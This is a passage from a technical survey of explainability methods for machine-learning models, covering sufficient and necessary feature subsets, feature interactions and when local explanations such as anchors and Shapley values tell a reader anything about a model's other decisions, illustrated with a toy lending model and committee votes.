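The corrected network still recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but 43% with one, so much of the bias remained. Hesse and colleagues nevertheless consider the bias removed, because the network's accuracy on images without patches matched that of a network trained on unbiased data.

### Degrees of sufficiency and necessity

Another reply is to measure how necessary the listed features are as well as how sufficient. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define both as probabilities over a stated population. For a condition $c$ and an outcome $y$,

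$$PS(c,y)=\Pr[f(z)=y\mid c(z)],\qquad PN(c,y)=\Pr[c(z)\mid f(z)=y].$$

Sufficiency is the share of cases meeting the condition that also have the outcome, like an anchor's precision. Necessity is the share of cases with the outcome that also meet the condition. If a subset of features is valued by its sufficiency, a feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding that feature raises sufficiency.

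The lender approves 13 of the 32 possible kinds of applicant, which is 40.6% of applicants if the five features are independent fair coin flips. The measures for this applicant's features are as follows.

| Feature | Points | Sufficiency for approval | Necessity for approval | Shapley value, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady job | +3 | 68.75% | 84.6% | 37.7 |
| Savings | +2 | 56.25% | 69.2% | 11.7 |
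| Guarantor | +2 | 56.25% | 69.2% | 11.7 |
| Long residence | +1 | 50% | 61.5% | 9.1 |
| Past default | −2 | 25% | 30.8% | −10.7 |

All three measures rank the features correctly, and the default now appears as a reason against approval. They still distort the features' relative weights. The job is worth one and a half times as many points as savings but has more than three times the Shapley value. All three measures use only the decision, not the score, so they don't show the margin either.

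Instead of such a table, LENS, the method that Watson and colleagues propose, reports all the minimal combinations of features whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold, and the share of positive outcomes that they cover together. At a threshold of 85%, it would return three pairs: the job with savings, the job with a guarantor, and the job with long residence. Together they cover 11 of the 13 kinds of approved applicant. The other two kinds have no job but have savings, a guarantor and no default. At 75%, LENS would also return savings with a guarantor, which raises the coverage to 100%. Listing all the pairs corrects the impression that any one of them was indispensable, but the list still leaves out the default.

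The definitions can identify a counter-reason if we ask what would be sufficient for *refusal*. The lender refuses 12 of the 16 kinds of applicant with a default, so the default is 75% sufficient for refusal. In their experiments, Watson and colleagues look for changes to the input that would produce the opposite outcome, rather than facts about the input that already favour it.

Anchors fell short of the required 90% sufficiency for 14% of 100 loan applications from a German credit dataset, while Watson and colleagues' method met it for all of them. Their method is this reliable because it checks every combination of features, which is practical only when there are few. For spam emails, they reduced each message to ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

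### One subset for both demands

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, by Beepul Bharti, Paul Yi and Jeremias Sulam, looks for a single subset that does well on both counts. Let $f_S(x)$ be the average prediction when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the others vary, and let $f_\varnothing(x)$ be the average when all of them vary. The two gaps are

$$\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S)=|f(x)-f_S(x)|,\qquad \Delta_{\text{nec}}(S)=|f_{\bar S}(x)-f_\varnothing(x)|.$$

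A small first gap means that $S$ alone nearly reproduces the prediction. A small second gap means that without $S$, the model predicts about what it would if it knew nothing. This asks more than the usual definition of a necessary subset, for which any change of prediction is enough. The method minimises

$$\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S)+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{nec}}(S)$$

among subsets up to a chosen size. If the minimum is $\epsilon$, the sufficiency gap is at most $\epsilon/\alpha$ and the necessity gap at most $\epsilon/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha=1/2$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, for example, neither gap exceeds 0.1.

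The second demand adds nothing for the lender's score. Applicants in the coin-flip population score 3 on average. If the features in $S$ are worth $P$ points in total, fixing them gives an average of $3+P/2$, which is $|6-P|/2$ away from the applicant's 6. Fixing only the *other* features gives $3+(6-P)/2$, which is also $|6-P|/2$ away from the average of 3. The two gaps are equal for every subset, so $\alpha$ makes no difference. The same holds for any additive model with independent features, because both gaps measure the total contribution of the features outside $S$. The smallest subsets with no gap are again ABD and ACD, which leave out the default.

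In Bharti and colleagues' experiment with a linear model, the best subset did change with $\alpha$. Their features were correlated, so the remaining features carried information about the missing ones. The best subset also changed with $\alpha$ for a classifier that used ten census features to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000.

Identifying necessary features helps most when several parts of an input are each sufficient for the prediction. On brain scans with several bleeds, the sufficient regions covered one or two bleeds but never all of them, while the necessary regions included at least part of every bleed. A doctor would prefer the necessary regions. But hiding all the bleeds in one scan lowered the predicted probability of a bleed only to about 0.64, the network's output for an average image. The definition counts the hidden regions as necessary, although a network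 with a 50% cutoff would still report a bleed.

Bharti and colleagues also explained a network that detects smiles. The sufficient region was the mouth. When they kept the rest of the face and had a generative model redraw the mouth, the model drew another smile, so the prediction didn't change. The necessary region also included the eyes and dimples, and when the model redrew those too, about half of the faces had no smile. They conclude that the eyes and dimples help the network detect a smile. However, a network that used only the mouth would produce the same result, because the generative model drew the mouth to match the eyes and dimples when those were kept.

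*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, by David Kelly and Hana Chockler, starts with a set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary under masking, then adds *adjustment pixels* until the model's confidence equals its confidence on the whole image.

All four of the lender's pairs are already necessary as well as sufficient, since removing any one pair leaves at most 2 points. Job and savings score 5, so adding long residence restores the original 6 without mentioning the default. Savings and guarantor score 4, and the only way to reach exactly 6 is to add everything else, including the default. Whether the reader learns of the default therefore depends on which pair the search finds.

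Matching a network's original confidence in an image label takes many more pixels than preserving the label. Across three networks, sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, while sets that matched the original confidence averaged about 53%. One photograph of a washbasin needed 82%. ResNet50 gave the label 60% confidence on the whole photograph, but only 4% on the small sufficient subset. Confidence rose to 75.7% on the subset that was both sufficient and necessary, and adding the adjustment pixels brought it back down to 60%. In combination with the others, those pixels therefore counted against the label, much as the default counts against approval, even though the network also labelled them "washbasin" when given them alone.

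## Interactions and context

In the lender's formula, a steady job adds 3 points whatever else is on the form. In many other judgements, a fact can count for more, for nothing or for the opposite side depending on the facts around it. An *interaction* is a combined effect of several features that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Interactions can make a sufficient subset as large as the whole input. Even when the subset is small, they can make it hard to interpret, because a list of features doesn't show how one feature changes the effect of another.

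### Certificate size

Complexity theorists call a provably sufficient subset a *certificate*. The *certificate size* of a model $f$ at an input $x$ is the number of features in the smallest one:

$$C(f,x)=\min\{|S| : f(z)=f(x)\ \text{for every}\ z\ \text{with}\ z_S=x_S\}.$$

Suppose all 101 members of a committee vote yes on a motion. The table compares three rules for deciding whether the motion passes. The last two columns give the size of the smallest subset of votes sufficient to guarantee the outcome, and of the smallest sufficient to give it a 90% probability when the other votes are fair coin flips.

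| Rule | The motion passes if | Provably sufficient | 90% sufficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any yes | at least one vote is yes | 1 vote | 0 votes |
| Majority | at least 51 votes are yes | 51 votes | 13 votes |
| Parity | the number of yes votes is odd | 101 votes | 101 votes |

In a vote among 101 members, a certificate is a set of votes that guarantees the result however the other members vote. Under the "any yes" rule, one yes vote guarantees the result. Under majority rule, 50 yes votes are not enough, because the other 51 members could all vote no. Under parity, the result depends on whether the number of yes votes is odd or even, so changing any vote changes the result and a certificate has to include every vote. Each rule fits in one short sentence, so a long certificate doesn't mean that a rule is complicated.

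The size can also depend on the input. If nobody votes yes, the certificate for the motion failing under "any yes" needs all 101 votes. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) rates a rule by its worst input, which gives "any yes" a score of 101, the same as parity. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) averages over random inputs instead. Nearly all random inputs contain a yes, so the average for "any yes" is about 1. *Certificate complexity* is the usual name for these measures, and *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) lists several variants.

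### Accepting a small chance of error

With $k$ yes votes fixed, a majority needs at least $51-k$ more from the other $101-k$ members. If those members flip coins, the motion passes with probability

$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}(101-k,\tfrac12)\ge 51-k\right],$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}$ is the number of heads. This is 89.8% for 12 fixed votes and 91.7% for 13, so 13 votes meet the 90% standard. Coin flips mostly cancel out, and a small head start usually decides the result. The saving grows with the size of the committee. With 10,001 members, a guarantee takes 5,001 votes, but 90% takes only about 128.

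Under parity, the probability stays at exactly 50% until the last vote is fixed, because a single member flipping a coin makes the total equally likely to be odd or even. Any threshold above 50% therefore requires fixing every vote, and at any threshold of 50% or less the empty set is enough. Accepting some error shortens explanations of additive judgements, such as a majority vote, but not explanations of a pure interaction.

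That contrast depends on the coins being fair. Suppose each member votes yes only once in a thousand motions, and today exactly one member did. Fixing that single vote preserves the parity result with about 91% probability, because the other 100 members will probably all vote no again. An explanation that meets a relaxed guarantee can also leave out interactions that matter only on rare inputs. Blanc and colleagues noted in 2021 that a single feature can be 99% sufficient when the only certificate is the whole input. One such rule copies the first vote, except on 100 particular inputs that each differ from the current one in a single other vote. Fixing the first vote then almost certainly preserves the result, although changing any one vote would reverse it.

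The 13 votes in the majority explanation are no more important than the 88 it leaves out. Any of the about 8 quadrillion possible sets of 13 votes would have done equally well. A newspaper that named 13 members as the reason the motion passed would meet the 90% standard but mislead readers into thinking those members mattered more than the others.

Shapley values treat the members equally, but they can't distinguish majority from parity. Under both rules, the chance that the motion passes rises from 50% with no votes fixed to 100% with all of them fixed. If this chance is the quantity to explain, each vote gets an equal share of the increase, about 0.5 percentage points, because the votes are interchangeable. The values are therefore identical under both rules, although changing one vote would defeat the motion only under parity.

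Interactions can also cause errors in the search for a subset, since a search that adds one feature at a time can miss two that matter only as a pair. Blanc and colleagues (2021) report that for some models with an average certificate size of 2, the greedy search behind anchors returns nearly every feature.

### Facts that change sides

In text, context can reverse a word's effect. Suppose a sentiment model gives "good" a score of 1, "not" a score of 0, and "not good" a score of −1. The minimal sufficient subset for the score of −1 is "not" and "good". A second model that subtracts half a point for each word would have the same minimal sufficient subset. A reader who sees only the subset can't tell whether "not" has reversed the positive effect of "good" or "good" lowers the score in every context.

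Similarly, in lending, a recent change of employer might count in an applicant's favour if the new salary is higher and against them if it is lower. An explanation that lists "changed employer" and "salary rose" includes the context but doesn't show that the change would have counted against someone whose salary fell.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has developed a vocabulary for such cases. He defends *moral particularism*, the view that sound moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. A central argument for it is that a fact can be a reason for something in one case and no reason, or a reason for the opposite, in another. Dancy gives an example from outside ethics. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

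In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy separates reasons from the conditions that enable them. My promise to do something is a reason to do it, but only if nobody forced me to promise. Dancy calls the absence of force an *enabler* rather than a second reason. Other conditions, which he calls *intensifiers*, make an existing reason stronger.

The table shows scores for these roles in a model with two features, a fact and its context. The score is 0 when both are absent, and the model approves at 2 points. The interaction is the score with both present minus the sum of the scores with each alone.

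| Role of the context | Fact alone | Context alone | Both | Interaction | Shapley values (fact, context) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second reason | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| Intensifier | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Enabler | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1, 1 |
| Reverser | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0, 2 |

All four models have the same minimal sufficient subset, the fact together with its context. A feature's presence in the subset shows that it was part of what was enough, but not whether it was a reason or a condition on a reason. Shapley values distinguish some of the rows, but they are the same whether the context is a second reason or an enabler. In the last row, the fact's Shapley value is 0, although the fact lowers the score by 2 points without the context and raises it by 2 points with the context.

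Even the full set of scores doesn't distinguish a reason from the context that enables it. In the enabler row, swapping the fact and the context changes nothing. If a model recommends an action exactly when there is a promise and no coercion, its behaviour depends on both conditions in the same way. A reader who identifies the promise as the reason relies on knowing what promises are.

Watson and colleagues argue that working with subsets of features, rather than single features, makes it possible to detect and quantify interactions. One of their examples is the text "read book forget movie", which a network trained on film reviews wrongly rated as positive. They replaced words with "plate", because the usual token for an unknown word itself received a positive rating. "Read", "forget" and "movie" together were sufficient for the positive rating, and replacing any one of them made it negative.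 Anchors, which fills in missing words differently, returned only two words, with a precision of 0.94. (The paper gives them as "read" and "movie" in one place and "read" and "book" in another.)

The fact that the result depends on all three words together isn't evidence that they interact. In the lender example, job, savings and guarantor also form a minimal sufficient subset, even though the lender only adds points. To find an interaction, one has to compare the score for the whole subset with the scores for its parts. Without those scores, a reader can't tell whether the network treats "forget" as praise or as a word that changes the effect of "movie".

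### Giving numbers to groups

An obvious remedy is to give numbers to groups of features as well as to single ones. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, begin by proving that single-feature numbers are not enough. Suppose each feature $i$ has a number $\alpha_i$. When someone deletes a set $S$ of features, the prediction should fall by the sum of their numbers. The *deletion error* measures how far this is from true:

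$$\left|f(x)-f(x_{\bar S})-\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\right|,$$

where $x_{\bar S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to 0.

Some rules output 1 if all their features are present and 0 otherwise. When such a rule has two features, deleting either one lowers the output by 1, so each feature's number should be 1. Deleting both also lowers the output by 1, so the two numbers should add up to 1. No pair of numbers meets all three conditions, and the errors over the three deletions total at least 1.

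You et al. prove a lower bound on the total error over all possible deletions. They computed the bound for up to 20 features and conjecture that it keeps growing exponentially. For this rule and an even number of features $d$, one can calculate the minimum total error directly as $\binom{d}{d/2}-1$, which is 1 for two features and 184,755 for twenty.

The total error grows more slowly than the number of possible deletions, which exceeds a million for twenty features. The average error per deletion therefore falls, from 0.33 with two features to 0.18 with twenty. But the errors are large for the deletions that people are most likely to think about. For example, one of the best solutions for twenty features gives each a value of 0.1. This is exactly right for deleting ten features, and most sets contain about ten, but it predicts a fall of 0.1 for deleting one feature, when the real fall is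 1.

With groups, a single number solves the problem. The group of all the features gets 1, which counts only while the group is complete. You et al. prove that if a model is a polynomial whose terms involve $m$ different groups of features, numbers for at most $m$ groups bring every deletion error to zero, along with the corresponding errors for adding features to an empty input. In the "not good" example, "good" gets 1 and the group of "not" and "good" gets −2. These two numbers show that "good" is positive alone and that "not" reverses it, which the subset could not show.

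The theorem puts no useful limit on the length of an explanation, since $m$ can be enormous. Describing a majority vote of the 101 members exactly in this way takes $2^{100}$ groups, or about $10^{30}$. Parity and "any yes" each take about twice as many. "Any yes" needs so many, despite being easy to state with "or", because these groups can only express "and".

In practice, one has to settle for a few groups and some error. Sum-of-Parts, the system the paper is named after, converts an existing network into one whose predictions can be explained in this way. A trained component selects up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the features. The original network makes a prediction from each group with all other features masked. A second trained component gives the groups weights, many of them zero, and the final prediction is the weighted sum of the group predictions.

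The table compares error rates on photographs from ImageNet-S and on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task. Two alternatives each use a single group: the 20% of features with the highest Shapley estimates, and the text or patches selected by FRESH.

| Model | Error on ImageNet-S | Error on MultiRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 9.7% | 31.8% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 36.6% |
| Highest Shapley estimates | 30.6% | 45.5% |
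| FRESH | 53.7% | 38.6% |

Sum-of-Parts has the lowest error of the self-explaining models, but on photographs it makes nearly three times as many mistakes as the network it started from. It explains its own predictions, which often differ from the original network's. It seems to avoid encoding the class in the shapes of its groups. A classifier given only those shapes guessed a photograph's class correctly 0.1% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 13% for the selections of one competing method.

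The added length is moderate, since accuracy stops improving at about five groups. Using two groups instead of five raises the error by 6 percentage points. But five groups that each contain 20% of a photograph can cover all of it, so the explanation divides the input into parts, with a weight and a prediction for each, rather than selecting a small part of it.

Such groups can be meaningful. On maps of matter in the universe, many matched known structures, such as large empty regions and dense clusters. The empty regions contributed 51% on average to the prediction of the universe's average matter density, and the clusters contributed 34%. But the system doesn't show how the features within a group combine. If it groups "not" with "good", the reader sees a negative prediction for the pair and again has to guess what "not" did.

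The additive models in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* avoid part of this problem because their design specifies which features can interact. However, the sufficient subsets computed from them are only lists of features, so they omit this information.

### Finding interactions in language models

A language model's interactions aren't known in advance, and a text of 200 words has more than a million pairs and triples of words to check. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the important combinations without trying them all. In its opening example, "Her acting never fails to impress", standard attributions give positive values to "never" and to "fails", as if each word were praise, while SPEX gives a value to the pair.

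The method describes the model's output on a partly masked text as a sum of terms:

$$\hat f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),$$

where $S$ is the set of visible words and each $T$ is a set of one or more words, apart from one constant term. A term adds or subtracts its coefficient $F(T)$ depending on whether an even or odd number of its words are visible. Each term is therefore a small parity rule. In this notation the committee's parity rule takes just one term and a constant, where groups needed about $10^{30}$ entries, so the length of an explanation depends heavily on the vocabulary in which one writes it.

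SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and that each involves few words. It runs the model on masks designed so that the terms fall into a few hundred bins. If one large term dominates a bin, changing the masks in a planned way flips the term's sign in a pattern that identifies its words. An error-correcting code recovers the pattern even when smaller terms disturb it. SPEX then subtracts the term and repeats the process to find others. The experiments used settings meant for terms of up to about five words, so the search would miss a parity rule over 101 words, even though that rule is a single term.

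The table shows the average length and accuracy of the explanations. $R^2$ measures how well an explanation predicts the model's output on randomly masked versions of the text. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for an explanation that does no better than always predicting the average output.

| Input | Terms | $R^2$, SPEX | $R^2$, LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film review, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
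| Film review, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film review, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Passage for questions with arithmetic, 128–255 words | 59 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia articles, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

For comparison, the best sum of single-vote effects has an $R^2$ of 0.64 for the committee's majority rule and 0 for parity. The gap between SPEX and LIME shows that interactions affect these models' outputs, but LIME's scores show that a good part of the models' behaviour is close to additive.

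An explanation needed 370 terms to reach near-perfect accuracy on a sentence of 8 to 15 words. Explanations of longer reviews have fewer terms than the reviews have words, but each term assigns a number to a combination of words. SPEX ran the model more than 30,000 times for each review of 128 to 255 words. Because the random masks hide about half of the words, $R^2$ partly measures how well the explanation predicts the model's output on text with missing words.

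Kang and colleagues also compared the interactions with human judgement. For one question about a collection of 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that people had only listed the sentences, without indicating how they combine. The match supports the choice of sentences but can't confirm that the model combined them as SPEX describes.

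A variant of the trolley problem gives a more direct test. The trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain the person who pulls it. GPT-4o mini nevertheless rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attribute most of the error to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

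Llama 3.2, a smaller model, chose the right answer 11.8% of the time. For this model, SPEX gave negative values to many words in the sentence about stretching, and deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This result supports the estimates for single words, but it doesn't test the four-word interaction in GPT-4o mini.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model runs by about a factor of ten. It uses the fact that important combinations usually contain smaller important combinations. When the researchers removed one word from a large term, the remaining set was also among the large terms more than 80% of the time on average. Decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX fits these trees to the model's outputs on random masks and extracts the terms from them. It works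 less well when a large interaction has no important smaller parts, with parity as the extreme case.

About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set for film reviews and for images with captions. That is few compared with the number of possible combinations, but far more than an anchor of two words. The terms also cannot be read separately. In the "not good" example, the interaction is negative because "not" reverses "good". In the review "Tastes good, refreshing.", the interaction is −0.6 because the adjectives are redundant, and either one alone gives the full 0.6. The different parts of a dog are redundant in the same way in a photograph that Kang and colleagues also explained. A reader needs the single-word effects to tell reversal from redundancy, which is one reason an accurate account of interactions is hard to shorten. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions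 are harder to read than single-feature scores, and they call for better ways to display them.

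## What one explanation says about a model's other decisions

An applicant who learns that a steady job and savings were enough for approval will probably expect the lender to approve other people who have both. People use most explanations this way, to guess how the model treats other inputs. A doctor, for example, may use a patient's Shapley values to guess what the model would predict if a test result improved. Whether such guesses are safe depends on the explanation and on what the reader already knows about the model.

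### What makes an explanation informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this into a mathematical test for models that use tables of data. The reader starts with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees. The prediction $f(x_0)$ narrows the class, and the explanation may narrow it further:

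$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \text{the explanation is also correct for } g \text{ at } x_0\}.$$

Almost any explanation rules out some function, so an explanation isn't informative just because it narrows the class of functions the model could be. A decision tree, for example, is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero. Learning that the gradient is zero at $x_0$ is therefore useless, because it rules out only the trees with a cut exactly at $x_0$.

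The test therefore looks at decisions on other inputs. Draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ inputs, and write $\mathcal{F}|_S$ for all the lists of outputs that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can give on that sample. The explanation is *informative* if

$$\Pr_S\left[\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right]>0.$$

In words, there must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation rules out a list of outputs that the prediction alone allowed. A method is informative for a class of models if its explanations pass this test for every model in the class and almost every input, once the sample is large enough. It is *fully uninformative* if its explanations fail the test at every sample size.

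How much one explanation reveals about a model's other decisions depends on what the reader already knows. If the reader knows that the model is linear, its gradient and one prediction determine it completely. If the reader also knows the gradient already, an explanation that gives the gradient adds nothing.

### The anchor theorem

For anchors, Günther and colleagues prove three results about decision trees on continuous features:

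- Anchors with a precision strictly between 0 and 1 are fully uninformative if the trees can have any depth.
- Anchors of any precision are informative if the reader knows a limit on the depth.
- Anchors with a precision of exactly 1 are informative even without such a limit.

Suppose a lender decides by income alone, and applicants' incomes are spread evenly between \$0 and \$100,000. The lender approves someone who earns \$60,000 and gives the anchor "income of at least \$20,000", with a precision of 95%. The rule covers an income range of \$80,000, and the lender refuses applicants in 5% of that range, a total of \$4,000.

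A reader who knows that the model is a tree with a single split can conclude that the lender refuses either everyone below \$24,000 or everyone above \$96,000. In both cases it approves everyone in between, so the reader can infer most of the lender's decisions from the anchor.

If the tree can have any depth, the refused \$4,000 can lie anywhere, in any number of pieces. Take 1,000 new applicants who all meet the rule, and suppose we want a model that refuses every one of them. We can build it in three steps:

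1. Refuse a sliver of incomes, at most \$1 wide, around each of the 1,000 applicants. Together the slivers take up no more than \$1,000, and we make them narrow enough to miss \$60,000.
2. Refuse some further stretch of incomes, again avoiding \$60,000, to bring the total to exactly \$4,000.
3. Approve everyone else who meets the rule.

The anchor is correct for this model, with a precision of exactly 95%, yet the model refuses all 1,000 applicants. We could make it approve any of them by leaving their incomes out of the refused ranges, and we could handle a million applicants by making those ranges narrower. Any list of decisions on a finite sample is therefore consistent with the anchor. A precision of 100% would rule out such ranges, so the reader would know the decision for essentially everyone who meets the rule. Sampling can't establish that precision, so it requires a proof.

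Every real tree has a finite depth, so the first result applies to a reader who doesn't know the limit. Knowing the limit may not help much in practice. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves. The proof of the second result uses a sample that requires all of them, leaving no freedom to adjust the precision. For a depth of 20, that sample has more than a million points.

The first result also requires features that can take infinitely many values. The original lender has only 32 kinds of applicant, and eight of them meet the rule "steady job and savings". If that rule has a precision of 87.5%, the lender refuses exactly one of the eight, so this anchor is informative even to a reader who knows nothing else about the model.

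### Other kinds of explanation

The pattern is similar for other methods.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with bounded gradients; all polynomials | Functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate |
| Shapley values | Trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
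| Anchor, precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision 1 | | Trees of any depth |
| Some input with the opposite decision | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest input with the opposite decision | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

Each negative result uses a construction like the slivers. A gradient describes the model only in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, so one can change the function there without changing it elsewhere. Shapley values depend on more of the model, but only on its average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact value with $x_0$. A random sample of continuous inputs almost surely contains no such inputs.

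The result for sums of one-feature trees is the most surprising, because Shapley values work best on additive models, where they recover exactly how much each feature contributed relative to its average. But if income's contribution can jump at any point, its contribution at \$60,000 implies nothing about its contribution at \$61,000.

The last two rows concern *counterfactual* explanations, which give a changed input that would get the opposite decision. If it is the nearest such input, the reader also learns that every input closer to $x_0$ gets the same decision as $x_0$. Practical search methods are rarely guaranteed to find the nearest one, and without that guarantee the reader learns the decision on only one extra input.

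The argument also applies to sufficient subsets. A subset that is sufficient under masking shows the model's decision on one extra input, the masked one, and a flexible enough model could still make any decisions on other inputs. A provably sufficient subset, such as an income of \$60,000 and savings of \$5,200, guarantees the decision for everyone with exactly those amounts, but if amounts can take any value, a random sample will almost surely include nobody who has them. A provably sufficient subset can pass the test only if the proof covers ranges of values or the features take only a few values, as on the original lender's form.

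### Is the test too strict?

A rule with 95% precision should still change what a reader expects. If 20 random applicants meet the rule, the chance that the lender refuses all of them is $0.05^{20}$, or about $10^{-26}$. The theorem is consistent with this because its proof constructs a model to fit a sample that has already been drawn, whereas a real lender's model is in place before new applicants arrive. For any model fixed in advance, the 95% holds for random applicants who meet the rule.

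Günther and colleagues count only what a reader can exclude with certainty. They leave readers who rule out models because they are improbable to future research. An earlier version of their paper instead measured the average ability of a class to fit random labels. The 95% rule would be uninformative by that measure too, because an explanation that excludes no list of outputs can't reduce that ability.

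They also say informativeness is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Calling it necessary seems too strong for some uses. The 95% rule is good enough for a bank manager who wants to estimate how many applications will succeed. It is also strange that a rule with 100% precision passes the test even if it covers one applicant in a million, while a rule with 99.9% precision fails even if it covers half of them.

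Random samples also represent some questions poorly. The applicant with \$60,000 in income and \$5,200 in savings may want to know whether moving house would change the decision. If income and savings are provably sufficient, it definitely would not. The test doesn't measure this benefit of the explanation because it uses only randomly drawn inputs, and the applicant is asking about a chosen one.

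Strictness is more reasonable when someone wants to know about particular people. Suppose 5% of the applicants who meet the rule live in one district. The lender could refuse all of them and approve everyone else who meets the rule, and the anchor would still be correct. Someone who suspects discrimination against that district needs to rule out this pattern, and a precision of 95% doesn't rule it out. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code, but they are concerned about high-risk and legal settings, where people expect to rely on what an explanation implies.

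An alternative is to ask how much an explanation improves decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the value of information as

$$\Delta=R_V-R_\varnothing,$$

where $R_V$ is the expected payoff of the best decisions one can make with the information $V$, and $R_\varnothing$ is the best expected payoff without it. Suppose a broker earns \$100 when the lender approves a client and loses \$100 when it refuses. If the broker puts the chance of approval at 40%, it is better not to apply, for a payoff of zero. Learning that the client meets a rule with 95% precision raises the expected payoff of applying to $0.95\times100-0.05\times100=90$ dollars. By this standard the anchor is valuable, although it rules nothing out.

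This standard is also limited, because the ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' framework already knows how features, predictions and outcomes are related. They prove that if this decision-maker has the features and the prediction, an explanation computed from the two adds nothing. The broker gains from an explanation only because the broker lacks that knowledge. Their measure of an explanation's best possible value therefore depends only on how much the features could improve the decision, and is the same for every explanation method.

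### Facts that restore information

More explanations of the same kind don't generally help. Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, except that overlapping anchors can be informative together. Suppose the income lender adds a second anchor, "income between \$20,000 and \$36,000", with a precision of 75%. Refused incomes then make up \$4,000 of that \$16,000 range, which is all that the first anchor allows. The lender must therefore approve everyone above \$36,000, except possibly for a set of incomes with probability zero, even though neither anchor has 100% precision.

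Facts about the model can help more. If the lender guarantees that a higher income never hurts an applicant, the \$4,000 span of refused incomes must lie at the bottom of the rule's range, so the lender approves everyone with an income above \$24,000. This guarantee commits the lender to much less than publishing the model would.

A limit on how fast the score can change has a similar effect. Suppose the lender approves positive scores and refuses negative ones, and an applicant learns that an income of \$30,000 would get a score of −0.3. If the score can jump, this doesn't determine the decision at \$30,001. If the score changes by at most 0.05 per \$1,000, the lender must refuse everyone within \$6,000 of that income. The limit can also be local. For example, a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a guarantee that it changes slowly within some radius of $x_0$.

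Such facts must be true and known to the reader. A reader who isn't told a simple model's depth is in the same position as one faced with a complicated model. Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote the paper, is due to speak on this work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2026. The abstract published by NeurIPS (2026) proposes accompanying explanations with concrete, valid interpretations. An anchor, for example, might come with a list of conclusions the reader can safely draw.

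### Attributions and questions about one feature

A reader may have a narrower question, such as whether a higher income would raise the score or whether the model uses a watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether attributions can answer such questions. It cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the study's survival measure.

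Their main theorem covers attributions with two properties. *Completeness* means that the features' attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on a baseline. *Linearity* means that in an additive model, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's term in the sum. Shapley values have both properties, and so do *integrated gradients*, which add up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

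Even when income is a model's only feature, a positive attribution doesn't show that earning more would raise the score. Suppose a lender gives an income of \$60,000 a score of 0.7, and the average score is 0.5. By completeness, the attribution is the difference, 0.2. It stays at 0.2 whether the score rises or falls just above \$60,000, because the lender can restore the average by changing the scores of people who earn far less.

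Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this freedom is general. For any behaviour of the model near $x$ as one feature varies, and any attribution for that feature, some model has both. Now suppose a reader must use the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as a rising and a falling score. Let *specificity* be the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

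$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

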